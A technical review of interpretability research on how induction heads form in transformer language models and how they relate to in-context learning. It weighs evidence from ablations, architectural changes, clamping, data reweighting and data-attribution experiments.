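The closest later experiment is in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Baichuan. It mixed neighbouring positions in the values (the vectors that carry what a head copies) as well as the keys. Each head learns two mixing weights for the keys and two for the values. In the paper's analysis of a simplified model, the setting that produces an induction head takes the key entirely from the previous token and the value entirely from the current one. This is the same as a smeared key with σ(α) = 0.

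The experiment used models with about 20 million weights, not counting embeddings. They were trained on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. A standard one-layer model had difficulty learning the task, while a standard two-layer model learned it perfectly. A one-layer model with shifted keys and values also learned it perfectly, in far fewer training steps than the two-layer model despite having half as many weights. Extending the standard model to four layers did not make it learn faster. These results confirm that the obstacle for a single layer is its lack of access to the previous token, and that removing this obstacle speeds up the learning of induction itself.

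Xu and colleagues also tested whether the shift helps another kind of learning. They generated about 200 random pairs of tokens, assigned a random third token to each, and trained models to give the third after seeing the first two. The model has to memorise these combinations, because nothing earlier in the context helps. The shift neither improved nor harmed learning on this task, so it does not speed up all learning. It could still help other forms of in-context learning, such as that done by the head that looks for surnames after "Mr", because this task did not require any in-context learning.

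The paper reports better performance or faster convergence in language modelling at larger sizes, up to 19 billion weights. This shows the design is useful, but a lower loss could come from easier induction or from another use of neighbouring tokens. The experiments on synthetic sequences measure accuracy on the induction task, so they don't show whether a bump in the loss and a jump in in-context learning occur together on ordinary text.

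A limited search for work from 2023 to 2026 found no replication of the original smeared-key test on language models. The search did not cover short convolutions, which also mix neighbouring tokens inside a model, so it may have missed a relevant result.

### "Interventional" or causal evidence about formation

Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence "Medium, Interventional" for small models, with and without MLP blocks, and "Weak, Interventional" for large ones. They reserved "Causal" for their ablations. As with the timing evidence, they gave the same grades to the claims that induction heads account for some of in-context learning and for most of it, although the second claim depends on how much the other mechanisms gained from the smeared key. The low grade for large models is easier to defend because they presented no modified model with more than two layers.

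They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning. On a narrow reading, this means that the ability to form induction heads, with little else that is new, is enough for a model to make the improvement. It does not mean that larger models improve in the same way, and they add that induction heads may not fully explain the improvement in those models.

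In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the experiment as a stronger kind of evidence. They write that the 2022 study examined, "by intervening on formation itself", whether the induction circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. They also report that the transition moves earlier "in deeper models", although the published comparison includes only one such depth.

The survey compares the experiment with a forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor. The continuations share all training before the fork. The models with smeared keys already differed from their controls at the first step, so anything the new keys changed in early training could have contributed to the later shift.

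Barez and colleagues write elsewhere in the survey that an architectural change can control when a mechanism forms, and whether it forms at all. The one-layer models show this for induction heads. But a change that controls whether induction heads can form doesn't necessarily affect only those heads. To support (d) more directly, an experiment would have to stop induction heads from forming while still letting other heads use the previous token.

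## Removing heads from saved checkpoints

The smeared-key experiment made induction heads and in-context learning move together, but it could not show claim (c), that induction heads carry out the computation behind the behaviour at a given checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues tested this in their third argument by removing attention heads from saved checkpoints, one at a time, and measuring how much in-context learning was left. They call these ablations "by far our strongest evidence" for the models tested this way.

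### What the procedure removes and what it holds fixed

The vector a head adds to the residual stream can change the information that reaches the output, either directly or after later heads copy it. It can also change where later heads attend.

Olsson and colleagues describe two kinds of ablation. A full ablation replaces a head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream change. A pattern-preserving ablation runs the model twice. In the first run, the experimenters change nothing and record where every head attends. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and force all the heads to attend as they did in the first run. Later heads can then copy different information, but only from the same positions. The main results come from pattern-preserving ablations.

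Reusing recorded attention when removing a head affects which heads look important. A previous-token head helps an induction head by changing its keys, and therefore where it attends. The recorded attention already includes this effect, so removing the previous-token head may appear to do little harm. The procedure therefore attributes to the induction head alone a result that depends on both heads.

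Freezing the attention simplifies the arithmetic in models without MLP blocks. Apart from a final rescaling, each head's effect is then linear, so removing a head means subtracting every term that passes through it from the model's output scores. The only term that passes through no head depends on the current token alone, so all in-context learning in such a model must come from its heads.

After each removal, the researchers ran the checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts as before and recalculated the in-context learning score. The effect of the head is the change in that score. If the score is −0.40 nats for the intact model and −0.25 without one head, removing that head reduces in-context learning by 0.15 nats.

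A second measure compares removing a head with undoing the phase change. For each model, the researchers took the losses on 10,000 tokens at the end of the phase change, subtracted the losses on the same tokens at its start, and scaled this vector of differences to length one. They then computed its dot product with the changes in loss caused by removing the head. For example, if there were only two tokens, and the loss fell by 4 nats on the first and rose by 3 on the second during the phase change, the scaled vector would be (−0.8, 0.6). If removing a head then raised the first loss by 0.8 nats and lowered the second by 0.6, the dot product would be −1, and the removal would have partly reversed the phase change.

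Induction heads have negative values on this measure, as expected. But the average loss falls during the phase change, so removing any head that helps with many of the same tokens can also produce a negative value. The in-context learning score is the more specific of the two measures.

The paper reports more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models. The six attention-only models have 252 heads between them, so removing each head at all 200 checkpoints would take 50,400 ablations for that series alone.

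### What the ablations found

In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For these models, Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence "Strong, Causal" both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. For small models with MLP blocks, they graded the evidence for the second claim "Medium, Causal".

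The researchers identified induction heads from their behaviour on random tokens but used ordinary text to measure the effect of removing them, so the choice of heads was not circular. They removed every head in turn, so the other heads served as a comparison.

Surprisingly, removing most of the other heads in that comparison appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context, so if a removal damages the general knowledge, the context can contribute more. Suppose the loss rises from 4.0 to 4.3 at the 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.8 at the 500th. The model has become worse at both positions, but its score has gone from −0.4 to −0.5, which counts as more in-context learning. Some heads therefore have negative contributions, and the positive contributions can add up to more than the total,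 so "almost all" can't be a simple percentage.

The paper also lists cases that do not fit:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, one head developed in the second half of training, was not an induction head, and yet had an effect like reversing the phase change when removed. The researchers do not know what it does.
- In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others.
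- In the four-layer model with MLP blocks, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model.

The unidentified head appears on the second measure, so it might help with tokens that improved during the phase change by some means other than in-context learning. Either way, it shows that removing a head can appear to undo the phase change even when the head did not exist during it.

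### What removing one head at a time can miss

If two heads do similar work, removing either one may have little effect because the other remains. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the rescaling before the output can further hide a head's importance.

The loss function alone can cause such masking, even when the output scores are simple sums. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.10 without either of two induction heads, and each head adds 3 to the token's output score. With both heads, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02 nats. With one head, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Removing either head alone raises the loss by about 0.35 nats, while removing both raises it by 2.28. The effects of the two single removals add up to less than a third of the joint effect.

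Removing a head also changes the typical input to the MLP neurons that follow, which can stop them from working properly and make the head look important even if it did nothing useful for the task. Removal can also hide a head's importance, because an MLP block might need information from either of two heads and work reasonably well with just one. The size of the effect therefore doesn't reliably measure the head's contribution.

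Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models because it would have taken too much computation. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each removal takes more computation. Their largest model has 1,600 heads and about a thousand times as many weights as their smallest, which has 32 heads. A full set of ablations on it would therefore take roughly 50,000 times as much computation. They left the grades for large models blank in this argument, and their causal evidence comes only from models much smaller than the ones their main hypothesis concerns.

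### Why a needed head need not have caused the change

Ablating heads throughout training provides more information than ablating them only at the end. Claim (d), that the formation of induction heads produced the jump, would be false if some other mechanism produced it and induction heads took over later. In the small attention-only models, the ablations are evidence against this alternative, because in-context learning already depended on induction heads when the phase change began.

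The ablations do not show what would have happened if the heads had never formed, because the model might then have developed a substitute. If the correct token has probability *p*, the derivative of the loss −ln *p* with respect to that token's output score is *p* − 1. Its size determines how strongly training pushes the weights to raise the score. If an induction head raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.10 for every part of the model that could have learned to predict the token. The other parts then have little push to learn what the head already does, so removing it leaves the token poorly predicted. In a run without the head, the push would have stayed strong, and another mechanism might have learned to predict the token, perhaps somewhat later.

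Nor can a null result at the last checkpoint show that a head was never important, since the model may have stopped needing it.

Ablation also does not show why the heads formed. If learning to compose layers caused both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning, removing the heads would still reduce in-context learning by whatever they contribute. In small attention-only models, they contribute so much that such a cause would have to act mainly through them. In larger models, it could also act through other heads, and the 2022 ablations provide no evidence either way.

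### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt extended the ablations to larger models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They mainly measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing ten examples of a task in its prompt.

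The study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of a task, called a function vector. For example, after a prompt with pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", these heads produce a vector that represents giving the opposite. Adding that vector while the model processes a prompt that doesn't indicate the task can make the model give opposites anyway.

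To find the function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on properly labelled prompts and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. They scored induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, much as the 2022 study did.

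The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the rest had an overlap of 5% to 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some that carry function vectors.

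The experiment had several controls:

- The researchers replaced each removed head's output with its average and not with zeros, because zeros can put a model into a state that it never encounters normally. Zeros and the outputs of random other heads gave similar results.
- They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads at a time, and compared the effect with removing randomly chosen heads.
- They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and tested the removals on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task.
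- In the main comparison, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and kept the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads.

Without the last control, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. With it, in models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. The paper shows the sizes of these drops only in charts.

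The comparison favours function-vector heads because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. Choosing and testing heads on separate tasks prevents a head from qualifying because of a quirk of the test tasks, but both steps still measure few-shot performance. Keeping the top function-vector heads also preserves some induction, since these heads have fairly high induction scores. The result therefore shows that large models can do without the other induction heads when their function-vector heads are intact, but not that they could do without induction altogether.

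Yin and Steinhardt also measured the effect on the original in-context learning score, which they call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads instead had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

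The results for the smallest models are harder to reconcile with the 2022 study, which found its strongest effects in small models. In models below 160 million weights, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. The studies differ in ways that could matter. Yin and Steinhardt kept the function-vector heads, used average outputs instead of zeros, and did not freeze attention. Their models also had MLP blocks, while the strongest 2022 results came from models without them. Even so, the 2022 finding may not hold for every small language model.

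Yin and Steinhardt then followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head moved in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could have helped few-shot learning develop, even though a large trained model barely relies on them for it. This remains a conjecture, and it does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. To test it, they propose removing induction heads during training.

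### Heads that lose the induction pattern

Xu also ran ablations to study heads that change roles. The turnover in induction heads described earlier concerns only where heads attend, and a head could stop attending like an induction head but still be necessary for induction.

Xu used random sequences in which a pair of tokens appears once and the first of the pair then appears again. A head's selectivity is its attention to the token that should come next, divided by the attention that token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu classified heads with a selectivity of at least 50 as induction heads. He removed groups of heads and measured the change in how often the model's top prediction was correct. As a control, he removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, using four to eight random selections.

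Matching the layers is important because heads in some layers may matter more than heads in others regardless of what they do. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) used a similar control, removing as many random heads as induction heads from each layer.

The following table shows results for Pythia 1B and for OLMoE, an open model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. The changes are in percentage points. The last column shows how many standard deviations each change is from the average effect of the random removals.

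| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation | Change at end | Distance from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Former induction heads, now attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction heads | not given | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | All former induction heads | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE | One former induction head, now a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 | −5.5 |
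| OLMoE | One former induction head, now an attention sink | not given | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | A duplicate-token head that was never an induction head | not given | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The Pythia heads that became attention sinks were important when induction first appeared but unnecessary by the end of training. A researcher who ablated them only in the finished model would wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant to how the ability arose.

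In OLMoE, some former induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. The induction selectivity of one of these heads had fallen from 156 to about 1, yet removing it still reduced accuracy. Removing another head, whose induction selectivity had never exceeded 1, also reduced accuracy. Identifying the induction circuit by selectivity score would exclude both heads, although accuracy on the task depended on them.

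Xu explains this by saying that finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction. The usual algorithm skips that step and relies on a previous-token head. However, Olsson and colleagues found signs of another algorithm in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The ablations show that OLMoE needs its duplicate-token heads, but they do not establish which algorithm uses them.

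The intact models were also right only about 4% to 5% of the time at the final checkpoints, so a loss of 4 points is nearly all of their accuracy. When the heads formed, accuracy must have been above 10%, since removing heads lowered it by that much. The smaller loss in OLMoE, 4.0 points instead of 10.3, therefore does not mean that its former induction heads had become less important. The evidence also comes from one training run per model, and only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads.

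A prefix-matching score, like Xu's selectivity, measures an attention pattern, which is a problem for claims that training events happen at the same time. If induction also needs heads that never show this pattern, the score may not rise when the whole mechanism forms. The score can also include heads that do something other than induction. In the 2022 study's full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its output score.

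### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing on another

Besides using attention patterns, researchers can choose heads by removing each one and selecting those whose removal has the effect they are looking for. This can find heads that a pattern-based score misses, but it makes it easy to produce a circular result.

Suppose a model has 144 heads and none of them affects a task. The measured effect of removing each head will still differ from zero, because any set of prompts gives a noisy estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 144 effects will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above zero. A researcher who picks that head and reports its effect on the same prompts will seem to have found something, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

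Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with the name that appears once, "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name. At the lowest point, the official 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names in only 31.7% of cases. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout, so the problem was not visible in the loss curve.

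To find heads that caused the wrong preference, they replaced each head's output in turn with its average output on prompts without a repeated name. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. Using one set of prompts, they kept the heads whose replacement shifted the model's preference toward the correct name, which left 21 of 144 in the official 160-million-weight model. They ranked these heads on a second set and fixed the selection before testing it on a third.

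Testing on new examples protects against picking heads by luck. Changing the names and templates as well protects against picking heads that have a real effect only for particular names or wordings. A positive result on the test prompts is informative because they could have shown no effect.

The effect held in all four models tested. Replacing the selected heads raised the difference between the correct name's output score and the repeated name's by 0.804 in the official 160-million-weight model, 0.180 in a separately trained model of the same size, 0.285 at 410 million weights and 0.381 at one billion. All four 95% intervals were above zero. On a stricter measure, which also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, the effect was positive in all four models but clearly above zero in only two.

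Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether these heads copy the name they read. They substituted the other name for the first mention of the repeated name, but only in the information that the selected heads received from that mention. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name in every model, which is good evidence of copying.

The models recovered as another head began to suppress the repeated name. At the low point, the head most important for this suppression at the end of training in the official 160-million-weight model gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. Removing it from the finished model lowered the score difference by 2.66, although the model was still correct 78% of the time.

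The effect of an intervention could even change sign during training. Disrupting the model's internal vectors at the second mention of the repeated name raised the score difference by about 0.9 at the low point and lowered it by about 4.1 at the end of training. Reports of ablation results therefore need to include the checkpoint, because results from the final checkpoint may be a poor guide to what the same part did earlier.

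Dahiya and Blondin also copied the suppressing head's final weights into the model at its low point. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final score differences in the model with 160 million weights, 68% in the 410 million model and 41% in the one billion model. The transplant adds a test of sufficiency to ablation's test of necessity, and it shows that what this one head learned is enough to correct many of the early mistakes.

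But the transplant, like the ablations, changes a saved model without repeating its training, so it can't show why copying developed before suppression. The suppressing head might develop only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data might set the order independently. Dahiya and Blondin point out that separating these explanations would require changing the data or altering how copying develops during training, then measuring the effect on suppression.

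## Intervening on induction heads during training

Ablation doesn't change the training run, so to test claim (d), that the formation of induction heads produced the jump in in-context learning, researchers have to train a model again with something changed. They can fix part of the network's computation while the rest learns, or change which tokens and texts the model learns from. Both methods can make induction heads form earlier or later. How much this shows about in-context learning depends on what else the change affects.

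### Supplying part of the circuit from the start

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on a labelling task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to give that character's label, so in the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, the answer is 0. Labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so the model has to read them from the context. The transformers had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP blocks. The default task used 50 characters and five labels.

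In an ordinary run, the loss first plateaus. The model has learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not how to pick the correct one, so it is right half the time. Then the loss falls abruptly, accuracy reaches 99.99%, and heads in the second layer become induction heads.

To find out what was slowing the model's learning, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the circuit. At every training step, they overwrote chosen activations with the values a perfect circuit would produce, and the remaining weights trained with those values in place. They call this "artificial optogenetics", after a technique neuroscientists use to control chosen neurons with light. They clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. When they gave a new network a fully trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if the first came from a network with the same seed,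 because networks with different seeds store the same information in different directions of the residual stream.

In the table, matching means finding the position whose preceding token is the same as the current token, and copying means raising the output score of the label at that position.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
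| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Passing that token on, matching, copying | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's whole output | Matching, copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
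| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the abrupt change comes from three subcircuits that have to develop together: the previous-token head, matching and copying. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed copying was easy.

They explain the plateau with a simple loss that depends on the product of three vectors. The idea still works if each vector is a single number:

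L = ½(1 − abc)²

Training changes *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc, so *a* barely changes while *b* and *c* are close to zero. Suppose all three start at 0.01 and the constant of proportionality is one. The product abc then takes about 98 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value, and only 2 more to reach nine tenths. The loss therefore drops steeply near time 98, although nothing about the task or the training changes then. If *c* is fixed at 1 from the start, abc reaches a tenth of its final value in 3.5 units instead of 98. If *b* and *c* are both fixed at 1, it gets there almost immediately, and the loss falls exponentially from the beginning.

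As another check, the researchers changed the task. When matching and copying were each learned on their own, adding more characters to tell apart slowed only matching, and adding more labels slowed only copying. Both changes delayed the abrupt fall in loss in the full model, so no one could have told from the loss curves alone that the delays had different causes.

Measurements on saved checkpoints can miss how one part of a circuit depends on another to develop. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave the induction head perfect attention in each, and measured the loss. The loss still fell abruptly across checkpoints, which suggested that copying developed abruptly. But when they gave the head perfect attention throughout training, copying developed smoothly. In an ordinary run, the weights that copy the label receive little useful training until the attention is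 good, so they appear to change suddenly too.

The study also shows that a network easily finds another way to solve the task when its heads are disabled or constrained. The researchers trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, testing each head in turn. Every head learned to solve the task alone, though later than the full network did. In another run, they forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network learned to copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one. Preventing a particular head from doing induction may therefore reveal little about whether the behaviour needs induction.

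Interventions can also have side effects. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token did little harm, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads normally help with copying. A researcher who forced only all eight heads might have wrongly concluded that previous-token attention hinders induction.

The division into three subcircuits held across five initialisation seeds, and changing the order of the data made little difference. The number of labels had a less regular effect, since the model sometimes learned as quickly with 15 labels as with ten.

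These experiments support (d) within the circuit, since a working previous-token head makes the other parts develop sooner. They can't test the broader claim about language models. The model can solve this task only from the context, and the loss counts only the final label, so it can't fall below the plateau unless some in-context mechanism forms. A model trained on ordinary text can improve in many other ways.

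### Reweighting the tokens that induction predicts

Researchers cannot easily insert a perfect circuit into a language model, but they can control what training encourages it to learn. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) did this by changing how much individual tokens count in the loss. It used a two-layer model with 3 million weights, 16 attention heads and no MLP blocks, trained on ordinary text.

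To choose the tokens, they measured how sensitive each head was to each token in a finished model. They varied the weights of one head slightly, many times over, while holding the rest of the model fixed. The susceptibility of head C to a token is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

where φ_C is the change in the average loss caused by varying the head, ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. A value far from zero means that the token's loss is closely tied to what that head does. With 16 heads, each token gets 16 numbers, and the researchers ran a principal component analysis on them.

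The second principal direction separated repeated sequences from other text. In one biology abstract, long enzyme names scored strongly only from their second appearance onwards. This direction accounted for only about 2% of the variance, and Wang and Murfet note that it reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, not the circuit alone.

They then trained new models from scratch with the most strongly scoring tokens weighted by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens on the other side of the scale kept a weight of 1, with a gradual transition in between. They trained 16 models, four seeds for each condition. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The unweighted models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had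 three.

Induction heads formed earlier when the chosen tokens had extra weight and later when they were suppressed, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the only control was ordinary training. A model might develop more slowly after losing any part of its training signal, and a run with an equal number of random tokens removed would have tested this. A general slowdown of this kind could account for some of the delay under suppression, though it would not easily explain why the heads formed earlier with extra weight.

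The intervention also affected more than induction heads. Previous-token heads responded in much the same way, perhaps because they are much less useful when the model has no reason to do induction. When the model had no incentive to predict the repeated sequences, its sensitivity to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed.

Wang and Murfet measured the heads and the loss on ordinary text, but not the in-context learning score. They plotted one run per condition, and the loss curves for weights of 0, 1 and 2 separated around when induction heads normally form. This fits the idea that the heads lower the loss. However, training with a weight of 0 gives no reward for predicting those tokens, whatever the method, so the model would do worse on them even if induction heads were only one of several ways to predict them.

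A second experiment in the same paper shows that an intervention can have the predicted result without working in the predicted way. Transformers learned to check whether sequences of brackets were well formed. The training data fitted two rules, one that checks the nesting and one that only counts opening and closing brackets. To discourage counting, the researchers added examples chosen to raise the local learning coefficient of models that count. More models did learn to check the nesting, and average accuracy on test sequences where the two rules give different answers rose from 0.310 to 0.497 over 100 models per dataset. But the coefficient fell for both kinds of model, and it fell more for those that check the nesting. Accuracy alone would have appeared to confirm the researchers' explanation.

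### Steady influence and an abrupt curve

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a similar approach on larger models and looked for whole texts instead of single tokens. They retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, saving checkpoints often while induction heads formed. For each training text *z*, they estimated how much learning from it would strengthen a chosen head:

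I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

The gradients cover only that head's weights. −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on the text moves those weights, and ∇f is the direction that would make the head better at copying on repeated random tokens. The matrix H corrects for the curvature of the loss, because a step of the same size has more effect in some directions than others. A text has high influence when the two directions agree after this correction.

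Many of the most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, code, database entries, and even meaningless strings that repeat a few letters. The top 10% of texts contributed up to half of the total influence.

The estimate is an approximation, so the researchers tested it by retraining. In the smallest model, they scored about a million texts and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. Masking these texts, so that the model didn't learn from them, delayed or weakened the head, while inserting extra copies made it form sooner. Masking or inserting the same number of random texts had little effect. This control is stronger than the one in the token-weighting study because it shows that the choice of texts matters, not just the quantity.

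Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found, more surprisingly, that the influential texts and their scores were spread evenly across them, with no burst of helpful data before the head's abrupt rise. They describe the spread as uniform over the whole of training, but for the 14-million-weight model their analysis covers only steps 1,000 to 1,999, so it doesn't test whether the pattern holds much earlier or later.

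In steps 1,400 to 1,500, while the head was emerging, they also replaced the influential texts with influential ones from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets worked well. Replacing them with random texts gave results that differed by more than three standard errors. The head's score kept rising even when the model learned from only 5% of the texts in the window.

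So a sharp bend in a curve does not require a sharp cause. In the model with three numbers, the loss pushes in the same direction throughout, yet the product stays near zero for 98 units of time and then rises in 2. In such a case, it would be a mistake to search the batches just before the bend for the text that triggered it. A change in the learning rate near the bend is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of two events (claim (b)), but ruling out scheduled changes doesn't rule out a shared cause, because steady pressure from the training data could make two mechanisms appear abruptly without any event at that moment.

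Masking or repeating texts changed how fast the heads formed, but they eventually reached similar strength. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction depends on the training data as a whole rather than on a few special texts. This is compatible with the near-absence of heads in the token-weighting study. Wang and Murfet removed the strongest induction patterns from the loss throughout training, while Chen and colleagues masked about a tenth of the texts in a limited window, leaving plenty of repetition in the remaining texts.

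In another test, the researchers asked a language model to describe the patterns in the influential texts and write programs to generate new examples of them. Adding these artificial texts raised the induction score at the end of the window in all four model sizes, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. The patterns came from the smallest model's influential texts, but they helped the largest model more than patterns from its own influential texts did. Repeated structure evidently matters more than subject matter.

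Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. (Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss at the 50th token alone.) The score changed along with the induction heads, worsening when the researchers masked influential texts and improving when they repeated those texts. They call this "direct causal evidence" for a link but acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible.

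The result shows that changing the data changes both the heads and in-context learning, but the data are a shared cause of both. Training on text full of repeated XML tags strengthens any mechanism that uses repetition, and if the model has several, masking such texts weakens them all. A comparison of attention heads in the smallest model is some evidence that the effect is specific to induction heads, because the selected texts influenced them about ten times as much as most other heads. The comparison doesn't cover MLP blocks or show what in-context learning would have been if only the induction heads had formed late.

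### Training without the incentive to copy

The studies so far changed how quickly induction heads formed. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, asked which abilities a model still develops when it has little reason to form induction heads. Their training method, HAPAX, excludes from the loss every token that induction could predict. In "Nora Quist missed the train because Nora Quist", the second "Quist" is excluded because the pair "Nora Quist" has already occurred, but the second "Nora" still counts, since the pair "because Nora" is new.

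They trained a standard model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, using the Pythia settings. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens. For a control model, they excluded the same number of tokens from each text, but at random. At step 5,000, the standard model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The control, which the token-weighting study lacked, shows that losing nearly a third of the training signal does not by itself prevent copying.

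HAPAX removes the incentive to copy, but it also lets the model lower its loss by avoiding whatever an induction head would copy. If the current token has occurred before and the next one still counts toward the loss, the next token is by definition one that has not followed it earlier in the text. Şahin and colleagues report a sign of this avoidance: the HAPAX model at first got better at repeating natural text, then got worse as training went on. A head that finds the earlier continuation could be useful for avoiding it, so poor copying doesn't prove that such heads are absent. The analysis of attention did find induction heads in HAPAX models, though fewer and weaker ones.

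To test in-context learning without copying, the researchers used 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of taking it from the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it should answer "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, so the researchers also tested prompts whose examples did not include it. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

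| Tasks | Standard model | HAPAX | Standard model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Overall, the HAPAX model did about as well as the standard one on the usual prompts and better on prompts that excluded the answer. On those prompts, both models began to improve at about the same time in training. HAPAX damaged extraction, where the answer has to be copied from the prompt. Of the extraction tasks with a significant difference between the models, the HAPAX model did worse on all but one.

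The higher scores don't show that HAPAX models are better at learning from context. When the correct answer never appears among the examples, repeating any earlier answer is wrong, so a model trained to avoid repeating what followed a familiar token has an advantage. On the usual prompts, avoiding repetition is a disadvantage in tasks with few possible answers. This is clearest in the sentence-level tasks, where the standard model's accuracy falls from 39.2% to 4.7% when it can't repeat an answer from the prompt. But avoiding earlier answers isn't enough to produce the right one from many possibilities, so the evidence that abstractive learning survives is sound.

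*From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a more direct design to separate the two strategies. In its prompts, copying a similar example and applying the supplied mappings lead to different answers, so the two strategies can be compared over the course of training.

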